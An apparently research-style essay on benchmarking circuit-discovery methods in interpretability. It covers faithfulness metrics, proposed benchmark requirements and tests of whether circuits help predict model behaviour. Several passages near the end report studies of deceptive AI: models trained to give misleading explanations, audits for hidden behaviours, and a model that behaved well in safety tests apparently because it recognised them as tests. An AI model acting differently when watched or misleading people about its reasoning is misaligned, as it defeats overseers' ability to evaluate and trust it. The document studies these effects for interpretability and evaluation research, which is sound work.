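Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner, their method for learning from groups of components, with the Matryoshka Attribution circuits that Arora and colleagues released. They scored circuits made of nodes on the public test set for all 12 combinations of model and task. They report 1 − CMD so that higher scores are better throughout, with a maximum of 1 for each combination and 12 in total. JuntaLearner's total was 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution's was 1.0. Matryoshka Attribution scored higher on CPR, mostly because of overshoot.

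These totals give an average CMD of 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution. Although Matryoshka Attribution's circuits lead on CPR, their CMD is worse than the 0.75 expected from a random ranking, which doesn't overshoot.

Concluding that JuntaLearner is nine times better at reproducing a model would be unfair, because Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and tested circuits trained to produce a large logit difference. The EAP-IG results suggest that choosing components differently for each metric matters a great deal, and Matryoshka Attribution might do much better on CMD if it were trained to match the full model. However, JuntaLearner had only one training run per combination, with no tuning beyond the choice of objective.

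Overshoot isn't the only problem. Both CPR and CMD measure circuit size on a linear scale, so the difference between 50% and 51% of the model counts as much as the difference between 1% and 2%. Small circuits, which are the ones a person might hope to understand, hardly affect the result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose the circuit recognition score (CRS), which uses a logarithmic scale and gives no extra credit for overshoot:

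CRS = weighted average of min(1, faithfulness), with each size weighted by its spacing on a logarithmic scale

With the nine submitted sizes plus the full model, the weights work out as follows:

| Share of the model kept | Weight in CPR and CMD | Weight in CRS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 5% (six sizes) | 7% | 61% |
| 10% and 20% | 28% | 20% |
| 50% | 40% | 11% |
| 100% | 25% | 9% |

Two curves for subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B show the difference this makes. In one, even the smallest circuits recover some of the behaviour. The other stays at zero until the circuit contains about 1% of the components, then overshoots.

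| Curve | CPR | 1 − CMD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Late, then overshoots | 1.01 | 0.95 | 0.59 |

The late curve scores better on both CPR and CMD, though by only 0.01 on CMD. The early curve scores much better on CRS. A curve that stays at zero for every size up to 1% loses 39% of the possible CRS, but those sizes carry only 1.4% of the weight in CPR. Someone looking for a circuit small enough to study by hand would want the early curve, because the late one contains nothing useful at that size.

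CRS also has a limitation. Because it caps faithfulness at 1, a circuit with a faithfulness of 7 scores the same as one that matches the model exactly. In the 12-way comparison, Matryoshka Attribution had a higher CRS for faithfulness than JuntaLearner because its average curve rises earlier. Matryoshka Attribution therefore wins on CPR and CRS, while JuntaLearner wins on CMD. These results don't contradict each other, but any one of them alone would give a misleading picture of at least one method.

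Arora and colleagues make much the same criticism of CPR, even though their own method scores highest on it. Their proposed metric, compactness, also uses a logarithmic scale but replaces faithfulness with accuracy. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the circuit gives the original answer a higher logit than the counterfactual one. It can't exceed 100%, so overshoot on some prompts or at some circuit sizes can't make up for failures elsewhere. However, accuracy ignores partial effects, which change the logits without changing which answer's logit is higher.

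In one set of tests, older mask-learning methods trained for a single circuit size had high CPR but scored lower than a simple gradient method on compactness. Increasing the penalty on circuit size improved their compactness but lowered their CPR. Matryoshka Attribution had the highest CPR for every type of unit. On compactness, it was ahead of integrated gradients for some types of unit and slightly behind for others. Training it more often on small circuits put it ahead of integrated gradients on compactness but lowered its CPR somewhat.

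### What the circuit track doesn't measure

Both of MIB's metrics are based on faithfulness, so they measure neither necessity nor specificity. Vaidyanathan and colleagues added tests of both, and JuntaLearner beat Matryoshka Attribution on both under all three ways of summarising the curves. These tests covered only attention heads, and some used as few as 17 prompt pairs.

The scores also cover only two possible answers. A circuit that keeps the right logit difference but makes a third word more likely than either answer gets the same faithfulness score. Averaging over prompts hides individual failures, and a single submission doesn't show whether the method would find similar circuits from another sample of training prompts. Nikankin's team had to filter out edges whose scores changed sign between samples, so this variation occurs in the benchmark's own data.

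MIB doesn't record how much computation a method used, and its circuit track doesn't require an explanation of what any selected component does. A submission can consist entirely of numbers attached to edges. The causal variable track does test claims about what a model represents, but it takes separate submissions, so researchers can score well in one track without having an explanation that would pass the other.

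## What a benchmark for large models would have to measure

MIB tests whether a circuit keeps a model's preference between two answers, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. A benchmark for larger models would have to measure more, because circuits that score equally well on one measure often differ on another. Some of the requirements below are published proposals, and others are inferences from published results.

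| Requirement | Who proposes it, or what suggests it |
|---|---|
| Several kinds of counterfactual input per task | Seth and colleagues, as a check of robustness |
| Models of graded size, some well above 8 billion parameters | Inference from differences between small and larger models |
| Submissions in any unit | Inference from the limits of current formats |
| Size and reconstruction error counted alike | Mueller and colleagues for size; the rest is inference |
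| Separate scores for faithfulness, necessity, consistency and specificity | Li and Subramani; Vaidyanathan and colleagues |
| Intervals over resamples | Méloux and colleagues |
| A stated compute budget | Inference from large differences in running time and tuning |

### Inputs and models

A single kind of counterfactual can hide important components, as swapping the names hid the induction heads in the IOI task. MIB fixes one counterfactual for each prompt, so any component hidden by that counterfactual is hidden from every method.

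CircuitKIT, the software library by Seth and colleagues, can alter prompts in ways that should change the answer, such as replacing one person's name with another, and in ways that should not, such as paraphrasing or adding an irrelevant sentence. For each kind of change, the library divides the circuit's score on the altered prompts by its score on the originals. A benchmark could report the lowest of these ratios, though a low ratio may only mean that the new counterfactual defines a different task.

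A benchmark should also report results separately for each kind of counterfactual. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the arithmetic circuit in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a faithfulness of 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.04 on IOI, while the IOI circuit had 0.15 on arithmetic and 1.06 on IOI. A circuit found from an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.84 on IOI. A search over mixed counterfactuals could likewise combine two mechanisms and appear to have found one that works for every counterfactual.

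A benchmark would need models of several sizes to test whether a method that works on GPT-2 small still works on larger models. Ideally they would all come from one family, so that differences between families aren't mistaken for effects of size. Seth and colleagues used EAP-IG to find IOI circuits in six models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, each from a different family. When they set everything outside the circuit to zero, faithfulness ranged from 0.24 in Gemma 2 2B to 1.00 in Phi-2, with no clear trend by size.

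The benchmark could report each score at every model size, along with how fast the score falls as models grow. This would be difficult because, as with MIB's larger models, there would be no exact edge scores to check fast approximations against. Organisers could compute exact scores for a random sample of edges by patching each one, but most of those edges would have no effect on the task. They would also need some tasks that only the larger models can do.

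### What methods submit

MIB's circuit track accepts nodes, edges and individual dimensions, and CircuitKIT scores heads, MLP layers and neurons. Neither format suits a circuit made of transcoder features or weight subcomponents. In a more open format, entrants would submit a function that divides the model's computation into units, along with a list of the units in the circuit. MIB's causal variable track already accepts such functions for activation vectors. A very flexible function could do part of the task itself. Organisers could check for this by fitting the same function to a model with random weights, where it shouldn't produce a working circuit.

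Reconstruction error can also inflate the score of a feature circuit. The simplest remedy is to test each circuit twice, once with the error terms running and once with them ablated. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, and ablating everything lowers it to 0. If a feature circuit gives 3.6 with the error terms and 2.2 without them, its faithfulness is 0.90 in the first test and 0.55 in the second. The gap of 0.35 depends on computation that the features don't capture. A circuit of heads or neurons has no error terms, so it gets the same score in both tests. One weakness of this method is that ablating the error terms can push the model into states it would never normally reach.

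The benchmark could report a circuit's size as both the number of units and the share of the model they cover. One MLP layer counts as a single unit but covers a large share of the model. Neither number measures how hard the units are to understand.

### How to score the circuits

The benchmark could take its consistency score from Li and Subramani and its specificity score from either of the two existing definitions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also want several summaries of each curve. Large units tend to get higher consistency scores, and specificity depends on which other tasks the benchmark includes.

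A benchmark may need to measure faithfulness separately on questions the full model gets right and questions it gets wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* and found that many circuits closely matched the models' correct answers but failed to reproduce most of their errors. The paper proposes error reproduction as a necessary but not sufficient test of a good explanation. MIB's current data would make this test noisy, because its accuracy threshold leaves at most about 12 errors among the 50 private colour questions.

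A benchmark would also need to compare every score with those of random circuits of the same size. In Gemma 2 2B, the IOI circuit found by Seth and colleagues had a perfect patching score of 1.00, but its result was only 1.2 times that of a random circuit. In Llama 3.2 1B, the ratio was 7.2.

Confidence intervals would show when a difference between methods could be due to chance. If a circuit answers 80% of 50 prompts correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 91%. With 1,000 prompts, it narrows to about 78% to 82%. These intervals account only for the choice of test prompts, so researchers would also have to repeat the circuit search on resampled training prompts. Repeating the search multiplies the computation and wouldn't reveal that a method returns the same wrong circuit every time.

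A stated compute budget would stop teams from presenting extra tuning as a better method. The benchmark could count forward and backward passes, including those used for tuning, and compare methods at several fixed totals. It would need to list the compute used to train reusable transcoders separately. Counting passes would not capture differences in memory use or how much work can run in parallel.

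### Predicting the effect of joint ablations

If researchers understand how a model's components work together, they should be able to predict the effect of ablating a new combination of them. Testing these predictions doesn't require knowing the correct circuit, so researchers can do it on any model they can run.

The idea has a precedent in image models. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) introduced COAR (component attribution via regression), which fits a score to each component and adds the scores to predict the effect of ablating a set of components. In an 18-layer image classifier, the correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged above 0.75 for most of the set sizes tested.

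Adding scores can't capture interactions, as *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics* (2026) points out. In the IOI task, the separate effects of ablating the 26 circuit heads and the other 118 add up to a 6.19 drop in the logit difference, but ablating all 144 together lowers it by only 3.68.

A version for language models could work like this:

1. Organisers choose a model, a task and a common set of heads and MLP layers.
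2. They ablate 1,000 combinations and keep the measured effects secret.
3. Each team runs any experiments it likes within the compute budget, then submits a program that predicts the effect of any combination.
4. Organisers compare the predictions with the measurements and with a simple baseline that adds exact individual effects.

The score could be:

skill = 1 − (average squared error of the method) / (average squared error of the baseline)

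A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than adding the individual effects. Suppose ablating A or B alone has an effect of 0.1 because each can compensate for the other, while ablating C or D alone has an effect of 1 because the model needs both.

| Combination | Measured effect | Baseline | Method's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| C and D | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
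| A and C | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The squared errors add up to 0.29 for the method and 4.24 for the baseline, so the skill is 1 − 0.29/4.24 = 0.93. Error is a better measure than correlation here, because predictions that are all double the true values still correlate perfectly with them.

Measuring 1,000 combinations on 100 prompt pairs takes 100,000 passes, about as many as the head-by-head search that took 97 minutes on Llama-3.1 8B. The same measurement would take about 14 hours on a model with 70 billion parameters if the time per pass grows in proportion to model size. The baseline also requires measuring individual effects, which adds to the computation.

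Organisers should draw some combinations from the components that the submitted methods rank highly, because a random tenth of the heads includes all three IOI name movers only about once in 1,000 draws. They should also score small and large combinations separately, because large ablations can damage a model so badly that predicting the result reveals little about how it normally works.

The same test could run on models with planted backups, where a second head takes over a step only when someone ablates the first. Organisers could build these models by extending InterpBench's training procedure. Training would have to patch pairs of components as well as single ones, or accidental backups could go unnoticed. A good method should predict large joint effects for the planted pairs but not for other pairs. Planted backups would probably be cleaner than natural ones, so passing this test would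 be a minimum requirement.

A large neural network trained on thousands of ablations might predict the effects of new ones with high skill but not explain them. Limiting the number of components and interactions a program can use would help, but someone would still have to check whether people learn anything from the result.

### Testing whether a circuit helps

Researchers already measure an explanation's usefulness by how much it improves predictions of a model's behavior. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a predictor guesses how a model will answer a changed question, first without an explanation and then with one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar design with both people and AI judges. Both papers test written explanations rather than circuits.

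Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did include circuits in *Pando*. They trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no according to hidden rules. For example, a model might decide whether to buy a car by checking between one and four of ten listed facts, such as its colour and horsepower. They also trained some models to explain their answers, either truthfully or by citing facts that the rule ignored. An AI agent saw a model's answers to ten cases, sometimes with the output of one interpretability tool, and predicted the model's answers to the other 90.

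| What the agent had besides the ten answers | Model trained without explanations | Model trained to explain truthfully | Model trained to mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |

The 90% intervals extend about two points either way, so circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Relevance patching, which estimated how much each fact affected the answer, helped in all three settings. When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it worked best. A benchmark therefore needs to compare a circuit with questioning the model, or it may credit the circuit with information that is easier to get by asking.

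This is weak evidence against circuits in general. The transcoders used for circuit tracing predate the training that added the hidden rules, so they may have missed some of what changed. Zhong and colleagues also suggest finding better ways to present circuit-tracing results to an agent.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" reduced this to one in 30. The researchers collected many such experiments and asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone.

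The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For one tool, the output explicitly stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases where the edit mattered. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that recovering the connection may require access to weights or circuits, which would be a good reason to run the test on circuits. They excluded activation patching because an agent that can intervene on the model can approximate the experiment it is supposed to predict. A circuit benchmark could allow patching while a team builds its circuit, then give the predictor only a fixed description of the circuit.

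*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that AI predictors can bypass the explanation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that, on familiar circuits, agents may recall published descriptions instead of working out what the components do. It would help to use new tasks and to give some predictors a random circuit described in the same format. If accuracy is 75% without a circuit, 77% with a random one and 78% with the real one, only one percentage point of the improvement comes from the circuit's content.

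In a second version of the test, researchers would change the model, for example by removing one skill without harming others. They should compare the circuit with random components and with simple methods such as changing the prompt. *AuditBench* (2026), in which agents searched models for hidden behaviours, shows why either version needs more than one model. With one training method, tools for inspecting the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With another, nine of 12 tools did worse than the agent's default abilities.

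### A scorecard for two methods

Suppose two invented methods, P and Q, each find a circuit for the same task. The ranges are 95% intervals over resamples.

| Measure | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.95 (0.93 to 0.97) | 0.70 (0.62 to 0.78) |
| Necessity | 0.80 (0.72 to 0.88) | 0.75 (0.66 to 0.84) |
| Consistency | 0.85 (0.81 to 0.89) | 0.30 (0.24 to 0.36) |
| Specificity (necessity minus damage to other tasks) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) | 0.60 (0.51 to 0.69) |
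| Skill at predicting joint ablations | 0.20 (0.11 to 0.29) | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.58) |
| Improvement in an agent's predictions | 1 point (−2 to 4) | 5 points (2 to 8) |
| Passes used | 300 | 100,000 |

The first five scores average 0.57 for both methods, but the methods suit different purposes. Method P uses little compute to find a stable circuit that reproduces the behaviour, so it would be useful for a first look at many tasks. But removing that circuit would damage other tasks almost as much as the target task. Method Q would be better for disabling one ability, although its circuit is less faithful and takes much more compute to find.

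The average also depends on which measures the organisers include. P leads by 0.70 to 0.56 if they leave out specificity, but Q leads by 0.64 to 0.50 if they leave out consistency instead. A leaderboard could let readers sort by any column, but it shouldn't combine the columns into one ranking.

### CircuitKIT and shared tools

Common software would make much of this easier. CircuitKIT, which Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, includes 13 search methods. They all save their results in one format that the library's tests and editing tools can read. Users can also turn a spreadsheet into prompt pairs by writing templates and check the data for problems before starting a search.

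The library runs six tests: patching, ablation, stability across samples, robustness to changed prompts, comparison with random circuits, and transfer to a related task. The patching test sets everything outside the circuit to its counterfactual value, while the ablation test sets it to zero. Running several tests on the same circuit reveals disagreements that a single score would hide. The table shows four methods applied to IOI in GPT-2 small.

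| Method | Patching score | Ablation score | Share of known heads found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.88 | 60% | 66 seconds |
| EAP-GP, which adapts the path between the two inputs | 1.00 | 0.22 | 67% | 140 seconds |
| CD-T, which tracks the relevant part of each activation | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0% | 25 seconds |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 13% | 3,322 seconds |

CD-T's circuit did well on both faithfulness tests, although none of its top 15 components was a known head. Twelve were MLP layers, which the reference list of heads leaves out. Seth and colleagues attribute ACDC's poor scores to forcing its edges into a circuit with a fixed number of nodes, so the comparison is unfair to ACDC.

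CircuitKIT makes experiments easier to repeat and compare, but it doesn't determine which test matters for a given purpose. Six of its methods have been tested on four model families, while the other seven have been validated only on IOI in GPT-2 small.

### What an interpretability benchmark is for

Any benchmark gives researchers a reason to optimise for its metric, as overshoot on CPR shows. To test how far optimisation would go on their own benchmark, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, a coding agent, try 78 ways of improving the predictor over about 25 hours. It raised accuracy by only one or two points over relevance patching, and the gains carried over to scenarios it hadn't used for development. This is mildly reassuring, but one short search can't show what years of competition would do. Private test data and several separate scores would make it harder to score well by exploiting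 a flaw in one metric.

A deeper objection is that researchers don't agree on what they want from interpretability. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list how to apply the methods to specific goals as one of the field's unsolved problems. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that disputes over methods persist because the field has no agreed end goal. Separate scores partly address this, because people who want to predict, edit or fully explain a model can look at different columns. They still have to agree on which tasks to include.

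Google DeepMind's interpretability team would put usefulness first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's shift from complete reverse-engineering towards proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen to track progress on a real goal. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now thinks it would have learned faster by testing them on such tasks than by measuring reconstruction error and sparsity. For instance, it had expected classifiers built on the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

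The main example of a useful result in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in some safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers suppressed its internal signal for being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda notes that a simple change to the activations worked better there than more complex methods.

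Leo Gao, who worked on weight-sparse transformers, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that understanding the mechanism makes it easier to work out what is happening when several explanations fit the evidence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* predicts that scoring usefulness will displace work on understanding. That could happen if a benchmark scored only usefulness, but it can report separate scores for usefulness and understanding.

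Keeping both fidelity and usefulness tests helps researchers interpret the results. If a circuit doesn't help an agent, the circuit may be wrong, or the agent may not have understood it. Fidelity tests can help distinguish these cases. Usefulness tests can show that a faithful circuit contains nothing anyone can use. Karvonen and colleagues also note that people need interpretability most when no other method can check the answer, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Researchers can't directly score usefulness in such a case, so they have to rely on how the method performed on proxy tasks and on whether its account of the model holds up when they intervene on the model.
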